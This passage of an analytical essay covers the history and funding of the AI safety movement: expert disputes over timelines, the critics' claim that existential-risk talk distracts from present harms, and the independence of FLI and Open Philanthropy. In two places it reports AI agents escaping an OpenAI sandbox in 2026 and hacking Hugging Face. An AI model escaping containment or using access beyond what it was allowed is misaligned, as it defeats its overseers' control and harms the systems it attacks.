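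Slate Star Codex also argued that the two camps wanted nearly the same thing. LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but still wanted people to "design precautionary measures", as biologists had done before genetic engineering became common. Horvitz thought even a small chance of disaster justified some effort. Bostrom's side was not asking for a ban on AI research. The two camps still disagreed about how urgent the work was, and especially about whether AI might improve so suddenly that there would be no time to prepare once the danger was visible.

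Being an AI researcher does not make someone a good judge of AI's long-term future. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Knowing how a translation program works helps someone say what it can do this year, but it helps much less in predicting what its successors will do in twenty years. Bostrom's argument about goals is mostly philosophy, which outsiders can assess. The complaint about expertise was strongest when a famous outsider described the state of the technology or implied that the danger was close.

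### The dispute about timing in late 2026

Deep learning led from the AI of 2015 to very powerful machines, so Ng was wrong that no realistic path existed. He was partly right that new ideas were needed, because deep learning required a newer kind of network to get there. People still learn from far less text than machines do, but this difference did not hold the machines back as he expected.

Progress has been faster than even the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected. They thought AI would not have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until after 2047. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Ten years earlier, no program could pass Etzioni's science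 test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour.

Legg's forecast was much closer than Ng's. In an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex, he predicted an AI boom around 2020 and a decade of rapid progress, with machines passing human level in the mid-2020s. But one good forecast does not show that the worried side was better at forecasting in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's progress no better than those who expected it later.

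Etzioni was right to distinguish intelligence from autonomy, but the distinction gave little protection because companies deliberately made their models autonomous. Customers wanted software that could finish a job unaided. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face did not need a will of their own to be dangerous. Control is now an ordinary engineering problem that researchers can study in real systems, so Ng's reason for not working on it no longer applies.

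His claim about the research of 2015 has held up better. Few of FLI's first grants went to deep learning, and the companies preferred training on human feedback to Berkeley's mathematics. That method came from experiments with working systems. Still, Christiano's FLI grant suggests that the early money may have helped by supporting people who were ready when such systems arrived. That is a good reason to fund a small field early, but it doesn't show that the field could already solve the problem.

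The AAAI fellows have not been proved wrong either. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without a machine that surpassed people in practically every field. The majority who chose "more than 25 years" will be wrong only if one appears before 2041.

The fears about regulation and funding have mostly not come true so far. The warnings did not lead to a ban on AI research, and investment grew enormously instead of collapsing.

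Rapid progress does not show that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and researchers remain as divided as ever on that question. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so famous outsiders are no longer the main source of the warnings. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero.

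## The objection that the agenda neglected present harms

Ng thought that research on superintelligence would waste researchers' time. Other critics think that talk about it also hurts people whom AI already harms. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. None of the programs misjudged more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misjudged 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Police who use face-recognition software with similar faults can arrest the wrong person. Critics also point to employers who monitor their staff with AI, and to the low-paid workers in poorer countries who label the data that AI systems learn from.

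Critics who raise this objection say that talk of superintelligence draws money, researchers and lawmakers away from present harms such as discrimination. They also say it lets a few wealthy people decide what "beneficial" means. The two claims need different evidence, since a small group could control the agenda even if discrimination received more attention every year.

### The claim about attention

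In 2016 Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, and the law scholar Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Timnit Gebru became the best-known critic after she left Google in December 2020, in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In a 2022 *Wired* essay, she called effective altruism's version of AI safety dangerous. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites that essay in its summary of the "distraction argument" that talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to improbable catastrophes is lost to people who are suffering now, many of them from marginalised groups. The paper calls the result "deferred justice", because equality has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks.

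AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, argues in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that longtermism might make the distraction so powerful. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. If the future could hold a quadrillion people, a research grant that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion has an expected gain of a million lives. Hardly any measure against discrimination can match that figure, although nobody could detect a change of one in a billion.

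Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such sums are only opinions, which researchers collect by polling experts about something that has never happened. They also argue that dignity and basic rights are not quantities that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh. They suspect that the method favours dangers with short, simple causes over those with longer chains of causes. For example, violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and weakened democracies could fail to cooperate against threats to everyone. AlgorithmWatch considers this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but admits that it would take empirical research to show that longtermists undervalue it. AlgorithmWatch accepts in its paper that work on present and future harms could in theory help each other, but sees no chance of this while one framework is "designed to override the other".

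This is a good argument against anyone who relies on the multiplication, as Bostrom did in "Astronomical Waste". But a person can worry about extinction without it. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Someone who gave no weight to future generations could still want to spend money on preventing that. The doubts about the probability remain, but a danger of this size can be weighed against other harms without automatically outweighing them all.

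### The claim about who decides

Loi and colleagues also think the framing takes decisions away from citizens. If superintelligence is assumed to be inevitable, they argue, people discuss only how to align it, and nobody asks which AI systems people want, who should build them and under what constraints. AlgorithmWatch adds that companies lose nothing by worrying about extinction, because their profits continue if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

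In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) traces longtermism to the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped that technology would free people from the limits of the human body and mind. She disputes the usual account that it grew out of effective altruism. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to a transhumanist email list, the Extropians. In Crary's account, Bostrom then turned transhumanist ideas into respectable academic philosophy, and technology billionaires praised the books and paid for the institutes. In return they received a moral theory in which building AGI counts as the most important kind of giving. Musk has said of his businesses that "they are philanthropy". Crary thinks that "AI safety" in this sense leaves out privacy, bias, the exploitation of workers and the energy that AI consumes.

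Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had published a similar history in 2024. They coined the name "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, and traced them to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued, on engineering grounds, that a system meant to do everything has no defined conditions of use, so nobody can test whether it works safely. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had noticed much the same difficulty in their 2015 agenda and asked for more research, whereas Gebru and Torres want developers to build narrower tools with a stated purpose.

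Another version of the objection comes from outside the rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy parties in the global North rank extinction first. It quotes an earlier complaint that they are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models as a harm that such a ranking overlooks.

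The histories trace some of the institutes' ideas to unattractive origins, but those ideas can still be true. Crary also argued in April 2026 that there was no clear reason to expect language models to become agents, but within months OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Worrying about extinction can also place demands on the companies, as when FLI's 2023 letter asked them to stop training their largest models.

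The objection about who decides what is beneficial is much harder to answer. FLI's polls at Asilomar could show what its invited guests thought was beneficial, but not what the people who would live with the technology wanted.

### Institutions built around present harms

The critics also had their own institutions. In January 2017, the month of the Asilomar conference, donors announced a $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, promised $10 million each, and the Knight Foundation promised $5 million. The fund was meant to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI. It supported a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which received $26 million between 2017 and 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance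 A.I. for Good*. That sum roughly equals Musk's gift to FLI and the Leverhulme Trust's grant to CFI combined.

Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who then worked at Google, opened the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017. It set out to study the social effects of AI in four areas: rights and liberties, labour and automation, bias and inclusion, and the safety of critical infrastructure. Foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation, have helped fund it. In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from MacArthur, Ford and other foundations, so that researchers could examine AI without depending on a technology company.

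In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, promised a much larger sum, $500 million over five years, to a coalition called Humanity AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes the coalition's purpose as making sure that people "have a stake in the future" of the technology, and lists subjects including work, democracy, education, security and the arts. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), the foundations argue that AI is "design — not destiny" and want to reduce developers' influence over how it evolves.

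These institutions have different priorities from FLI, but their money also comes from private wealth, some of it from the technology industry. Hoffman was one of OpenAI's first backers. Foundation trustees are no more answerable to the public than Musk is, though they may well fund people who are.

### What the institutes can say in reply

From the start, the institutes worked on more than superintelligence. FLI's first grants also paid for work on economics, weapons and ways for machines to explain their decisions, and CFI had projects on gender and on decolonising AI.

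The wider field is also more concerned with present systems than its reputation suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual cases, which can make an ordinary classifier fail. Other common subjects were deliberate attacks on AI systems and the difficulty of monitoring what a system is doing. Crary's description of AI safety as a concern with rogue AGI alone does not fit this literature.

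Still, Gebru wrote about harms other than weapons, unemployment and noisy data. The 2015 research agenda had headings for the economy, law and weapons but none for discrimination. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that safety researchers often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to their field, even when their own definitions of safety would include them. This matters because the boundary of a field helps determine whom governments consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want "AI safety" to cover all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and want political discussions of AI safety to include researchers on social harms.

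The institutes' supporters can also argue that concern about future risks from AI need not reduce concern about its present harms. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control may become more suspicious of all AI, including programs that sort job applications.

### Whether reading about extinction lowers concern for present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this last point in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

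Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about present harms, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

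The table compares people who read about existential risk with those who read nothing. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, adjusted for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
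| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk. Only one result suggests that they also distracted people from present harms. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Even after ten years of warnings about superintelligence, every group in June thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones,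 and more likely to do so.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make readers care less about bias or lost jobs. They provide little evidence about the effects of years of exposure, because participants read five headlines and answered at once. Participants could also rate every danger highly, but a foundation has to divide its budget and a parliamentary committee its time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

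News coverage of AI, which might influence readers through long exposure, focuses less on extinction than critics fear. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with research papers on AI risk and found that journalists gave more weight to tangible social harms, such as misinformation and malicious use, while researchers paid more attention to technical failures.

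### How far safety and ethics researchers work together

If superintelligence has divided the researchers, the division should be visible in their co-authorships. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 papers mainly about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

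They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers and found that 83.1% were between people in the same field. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the two communities form separate silos, linked by a few unusually well-connected authors.

Roytburg and Miller's method exaggerates the separation between safety and ethics researchers. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and then counted who had written papers together, so two people who always write together must receive the same label. By definition, someone with only pure safety papers cannot have shared one with someone who has only pure ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller checked the result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the link between labels and shared papers, so it cannot correct for this bias. Just over half of the authors, 2,328, had work that matched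 both the safety and ethics keyword lists.

Their other measurements show a smaller gap. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields, compared with 52.9% when the labels are random, so most of the concentration reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher are within five co-author steps of each other in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% for random labels. But the figure for two ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

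Researchers in the two fields work separately to some extent, but co-authorship cannot show whether one field takes money or influence from the other. The nearly equal numbers of papers suggest that safety has not deprived ethics of researchers, but this evidence is weak because about a fifth of the papers came from two conferences devoted to the social and ethical side of AI.

### Grants and laws

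There is little direct evidence on grants. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million for technical work. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* puts that year's grants from the Tallinn-backed Survival and Flourishing Fund at about $34 million, with 86% going to AI. Together these come to about $69 million for AI, while Humanity AI has promised an average of $100 million a year. This comparison overstates the critics' funding relative to safety funding, because Humanity AI also covers education and the arts, and Open Philanthropy has other safety grants. Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's total for AI safety at $336 million. Even so, money for work on present harms is no longer scarce by comparison.

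These sums don't show what the donors would otherwise have done. Open Philanthropy, given its roots in effective altruism, might have spent more on global health rather than on audits of hiring software. At least one foundation, the Packard Foundation, pays for both kinds of work. It belongs to Humanity AI, and its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for meetings where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI.

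The critics can point to prominent examples of law-makers focusing on existential risks from AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions the summit on these risks that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened in 2023, and SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at them that California's legislature passed in 2024. AlgorithmWatch reports that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, one of four senators who later led the US Senate's work on AI policy. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A House of Lords committee then warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers.

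But a summit can attract publicity without changing what most officials write. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI, including laws, bills and executive orders, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 2026. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers the 18 reports that AI committees in American states published. Both papers use the same list of 24 risks, eight of which appear here.

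| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with detailed measures | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 44% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 | 50% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 38 | 10 | 0% |
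| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 16% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 44% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 | 1 | 16% |

The central danger in Bostrom's argument, a machine with goals of its own, appears in fewer than half as many federal documents as discrimination does, and in none of the state reports. Migineishvili and colleagues report that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to over 131 by 2024. The first state law directed at developers of the most advanced models was California's SB 53 of September 2025, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

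The critics are right that some present harms receive little attention. Federal documents rarely mention job quality, the environment or the concentration of power, and almost never propose detailed measures to address them. They mention dangerous capabilities, another concern of the safety researchers, more often than discrimination. These counts of mentions cannot show that one subject displaced another, because they do not compare the years before and after the warnings became prominent. They also give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and omit general laws against discrimination that apply to AI without naming it.

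In the states, the hope of economic gain was a more likely distraction. Eleven of the 18 reports gave growth as a reason for studying AI, and the committees discussed its benefits in more depth than its risks. For agriculture, they mentioned no risks at all. Companies also played a large part in the discussions. New Jersey's committee wrote that the state should promote "public engagement and inclusivity in AI", but of the 35 outsiders who advised it, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

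## What the donors' money changed and whether the institutes stayed independent

Critics who complain that superintelligence drew money away from present harms assume that the money made a difference. If the grant-holders would have done the same work anyway, the donors achieved little. The opposite worry is that the money changed the institutes so much that they came to say what their funders wanted. The best evidence on both points is about FLI, because Open Philanthropy wrote candidly about the 2015 grants and American charities have to file public accounts.

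### What came of the 2015 grants

When Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in April 2017, FLI's grant-holders had been working for about a year and a half and had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers. That is a little over one paper for each of the 37 projects, a respectable rate for small grants, many of which still had more than a year to run. FLI also reported 87 workshops, but this figure includes workshops that the grant-holders only took part in.

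Open Philanthropy tried to estimate which projects had depended on the money. It thought nine were promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. It considered four others particularly likely to help the field grow, but did not say whether they would have gone ahead anyway. It was less impressed by the six projects on policy and strategy. It thought some of them would probably have happened anyway, and doubted that it would have funded any of them itself. Another eight grants went to people or organisations within effective altruism, which it thought were "somewhat likely" to have done similar work without FLI.

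Nine projects are about a quarter of the total, and the foundation had little confidence even in that number because it had not studied the projects in depth. This was also not an outside evaluation, because Daniel Dewey, who made some of the judgements, had helped FLI run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him.

The foundation was just as unsure about its own $1,186,000. Of the eight or so projects that had been below the cut-off before it contributed, six had gone fairly well after a year and two had made less progress than expected. But FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other grants. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought the benefits were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time.

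### Following individual grants

The grants also supported people early in their careers, so papers may be the wrong thing to count. In a project summary published by the Future of Life Institute, Christiano expected two difficulties with counterfactual oversight: the machine might wrongly predict what its overseer would have wanted, and the overseer might face questions too complicated to judge unaided. The second later became a major subject of the companies' safety research.

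After helping to develop training on human feedback at OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the center also started an organisation, now called METR, to evaluate the companies' systems. FLI can take only a little credit for this, because Christiano already had the idea when he applied, and OpenAI paid for the experiments that made him well known.

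The money probably mattered more to AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on when and how advanced AI might arrive. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI, together enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. A project that small could easily have stopped without the grants. Instead, Grace and her colleagues ran the first of their large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, and the series has become a standard source on what they expect. If under $60,000 kept the project going, few grants in the round were better value.

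Russell's group published the assistance game and the off-switch game in 2016, while he had $342,727 from FLI for work on value alignment. He had proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and also had money from the Leverhulme Trust and the American military, so he would surely have done some of this work anyway. Owain Evans received a grant for a related problem, developing algorithms that could infer the values of people who procrastinate and act on impulse. He planned to compare the results with people's own judgements of their preferences. Researchers at CHAI later had to allow for human error in much the same way. Evans went on to study whether language models tell the truth.

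MIRI's $250,000 grant has had less visible effect. In its proposal, MIRI recalled Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, decades before anyone could reach space. MIRI hoped to lay similar theoretical groundwork for AI with simplified models, including a better model of a machine that does not resist correction. The companies have so far made little use of this work. Delaney and colleagues found only two papers from the three leading developers in the category that included it. MIRI had also been working on such questions for years and would have continued without the grant.

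The round influenced the companies partly through the people it brought together. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, organised a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2016 with support from the programme. That June he, Christiano, Amodei and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described accidents that ordinary machine learning systems might cause and suggested experiments on preventing them. Amodei, the first author, had reviewed FLI's applications. Campos and Schiff credit such research with bringing AI safety into mainstream academia. But most of the six worked at Google or OpenAI, so the companies deserve at least as much credit for the paper as FLI's donors.

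FLI may also have influenced much larger funders. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter of January 2015. Russell then urged the agency to use language like FLI's in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell had more influence over government funders than it had thought. It also suspected that the publicity had influenced a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no evidence of a causal link.

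### The forecast about CHAI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that, within two years, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. It does not appear to have published the outcome.

The spending condition was hard to meet with the money CHAI had. Its five-year grant averaged $1.11 million a year. Open Philanthropy listed three other sources of funding for Russell. Grants from FLI and the Leverhulme Trust came to roughly $260,000 a year if he spent each evenly over its term, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency provided $280,000 in total. Even if he had spent all of that $280,000 in one year, the total would have been about $1.65 million, and he had already committed most of the smaller grants. To meet the condition, CHAI would have had to spend its five-year grant faster at the start or find another large donor.

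Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, which would have nearly closed the gap. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the answer, because such grants were very competitive and the decision was months away. The application complicates the claim that CHAI would not exist without Open Philanthropy, because with luck Russell might have started a similar centre on public money a year or so later.

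The reputation condition was easier to meet, since the foundation already admired Russell and would be asking its own advisers. In 2021 the foundation more than doubled the grant, which shows it still thought well of the centre. The increase is little evidence of whether CHAI had met the spending condition by August 2018.

### Why the growth of the field proves little

AI safety is now a much larger field than it was in 2015. At the twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller searched, 3,483 papers from 2020 to 2025 matched their safety keywords, and 4,564 people had written at least two papers on safety or ethics. FLI's first grants produced 43 papers.

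The rest of AI research grew too. Safety accounted for only about 3.4% of papers at those conferences, and without a comparable share for 2015, nobody can tell whether it grew faster than AI research in general. Other donors also funded AI, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that technology-minded donors were giving hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and development by the late 2010s. Companies hired safety researchers for reasons of their own, and some people whom the institutes had not persuaded changed their minds because of ChatGPT. Bengio signed FLI's letter in 2015 but changed the direction of his research only after he tried the chatbot.

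Campos and Schiff explain the difficulty with an imaginary researcher, Alice, who wins a grant. The grant's effect is the difference between her results and what would have happened without it. If ten other teams are working on the same question, one of them might have found the answer soon afterwards. Or the money might have gone to Bob, who might have done better or worse. Environmental charities can at least measure carbon dioxide or the quality of a river. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has no such measure, so it relies on its own theory of what will help.

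FLI received nearly 300 applications, so a researcher could partly test the grants' effect by comparing applicants who only just won with those who only just missed. If the winners did far more safety research over the next decade, the money probably caused some of the difference. But FLI kept the rejected proposals confidential, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

The effect of the donors' money is clearer for organisations than for ideas. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million to reduce risks from advanced AI, according to Campos and Schiff, including money for fellowships, conferences, FHI and MIRI. Some recipients would have been much smaller without it, and others would not have existed. The number of new organisations does not show whether the research was worth the money.

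### The gift that freed FLI from fundraising

In 2020 FLI spent $468,809 and paid no salaries. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, nearly a hundred times as much, mainly because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a huge quantity of Shiba Inu coins in 2021. The table uses the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

| Year | Contributions (millions) | Spending (millions) | Net assets at end of year (millions) |
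|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 | $0.5 | $2.4 |
| 2021 | $670.5 | $16.1 | $537.1 |
| 2022 | $0.02 | $379.0 | $11.6 |
| 2023 | $4.9 | $16.3 | $1.2 |
| 2024 | $21.1 | $17.4 | $5.1 |

Nearly all of the $670.5 million must have come from Buterin, since FLI had never before raised more than $3.3 million in a year. But FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold in 2021, presumably because the price of the coins had fallen before it sold them.

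The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) net assets collapsed in 2022 mostly because of $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations and $150.8 million in investment losses, according to its accounts. About half of the grant money went to two new bodies that FLI had established, with $162.6 million going to the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to the Future of Life Foundation. (The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley.) Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a page on a fundraising website, dates both payments to 2025, but the recipients' filings, republished by Siviq and Cause IQ, show that the money arrived in 2022. Kindora lists no other grant larger than $10 million, which leaves most of the remaining $185 million unexplained.

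Some of the money has since come back to FLI. The institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show that $21.05 million of the $21.1 million it received in donations in 2024 arrived as investments. Kindora lists a grant of exactly that amount from the Lightcone Foundation to FLI, so all other donors that year contributed less than $100,000 in total. FLI was almost certainly still funded by Buterin's gift in 2024, although the table makes it look as if it had found generous new donors.

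The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes the gift as unconditional and says that part of it serves as an endowment. FLI did little fundraising in 2025 and covered the gap between its income and spending from these reserves. It granted $26.7 million to other charities, more than twice Musk's entire 2015 gift. It also spent $5 million on staff, $6.5 million on contractors and professional fees, and $5.8 million on media and outreach. The media and outreach figure was about three times what FLI had spent on marketing and communication in 2024. FLI, which volunteers had once run to finance other people's research, was now also paying for large campaigns of its own.

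Buterin publicly broke with FLI in March 2026. He had no obvious way to make it change course, because he had given his money without conditions five years earlier. FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Their quarrel is reasonable evidence that FLI's largest donor does not control it.

An institute with an endowment also doesn't have to persuade outsiders that its work deserves support. In 2024, FLI's five directors were its five founders. Tegmark, its president, also leads the Lightcone Foundation, whose filing discloses that its president and treasurer are related. Kindora lists three FLI grants totaling $8.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark founded. FLI has a conflict-of-interest policy, and founders often set up several related charities. Still, the accounts give more reason to ask about the founders' influence on FLI than about the donors'.

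### Friends, housemates and reviewers

The institutes had many ties to their funders from the beginning, and people know about them largely because Open Philanthropy published them. A tie, meaning a friendship, job or investment, gives someone an opportunity to influence a decision. Showing that they did influence it requires some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

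In its 2015 account of the FLI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in its decisions. Five applicants had connections with FHI, where Beckstead had worked. The Centre for Effective Altruism and MIRI each submitted two proposals. Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre. MIRI's former director, Muehlhauser, had moved to GiveWell, which then included Open Philanthropy, and his successor, Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. One of the analysts, Helen Toner, later sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman. Another applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser to the foundation.

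Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged the proposals on quality, without favouring either established academics or the existing AI safety community. The results are compatible with that, though an outsider cannot check whether stronger proposals lost. People and organisations within effective altruism received eight of the 37 grants, a large share for a small movement but not a surprising one, given that few others had studied the subject.

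Amodei, an adviser to the foundation, influenced the review before the foundation had promised FLI any money. The foundation believed that the ten proposals he helped through the first round would not have advanced without him. But the panel did not simply follow him, since it later rejected at least four of the ten. His role also does not show that Anthropic steered FLI, because Anthropic did not exist until 2021. In 2015 he worked for Baidu, where Ng was chief scientist.

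FLI wanted the foundation's money, so it had a reason to please the foundation, and it adopted most of Lempel's suggestions about communicating with applicants. These were mainly practical, such as explaining the limit on overheads. Open Philanthropy had "some reservations" about FLI's plans, but the foundation later gave FLI $100,000 for general expenses without getting the plans changed first, which suggests that it did not have full control over FLI.

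### Donors who also backed the developers

The ties became more serious when the same donors invested in AI companies. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and Fortune (2020) reports that this experience first made him fear superhuman AI. He later co-founded CSER and FLI and donated to FHI. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, in which Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn thus helps direct an institute that criticises AI developers, and he has invested in two of them.

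Tallinn's investments give him a financial reason to prefer that regulators restrain Anthropic's rivals rather than Anthropic. FLI says that he has one vote among five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. FLI's actions are better evidence of its independence than that policy. In the 2023 letter, it asked every developer, including Anthropic, to stop training larger models, and in 2026 it publicly attacked Anthropic. If Tallinn has tried to protect his investment through FLI, he has had little success.

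FLI also refuses donations from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build AGI. It names Anthropic and SpaceXAI as examples, although SpaceXAI's owner, Musk, paid for FLI's first grants. The rule removes the simplest way for a company to buy favour, but it does not cover individual shareholders such as Tallinn, who has donated to FLI in the past.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, more than five times what it had given CHAI the year before. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant. Daniela Amodei is now Anthropic's president, and Karnofsky joined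 the company in 2025.

In this case the foundation openly sought influence over OpenAI. Its grant averaged $10 million a year, about a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017, and came with a voting seat on the board. Campos and Schiff report a long dispute about the results. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous research. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave the foundation some influence over how much OpenAI prioritized safety. They are probably right about the money, at least after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, but nobody has shown what the board seat achieved.

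### The accusation that safety groups work for Anthropic

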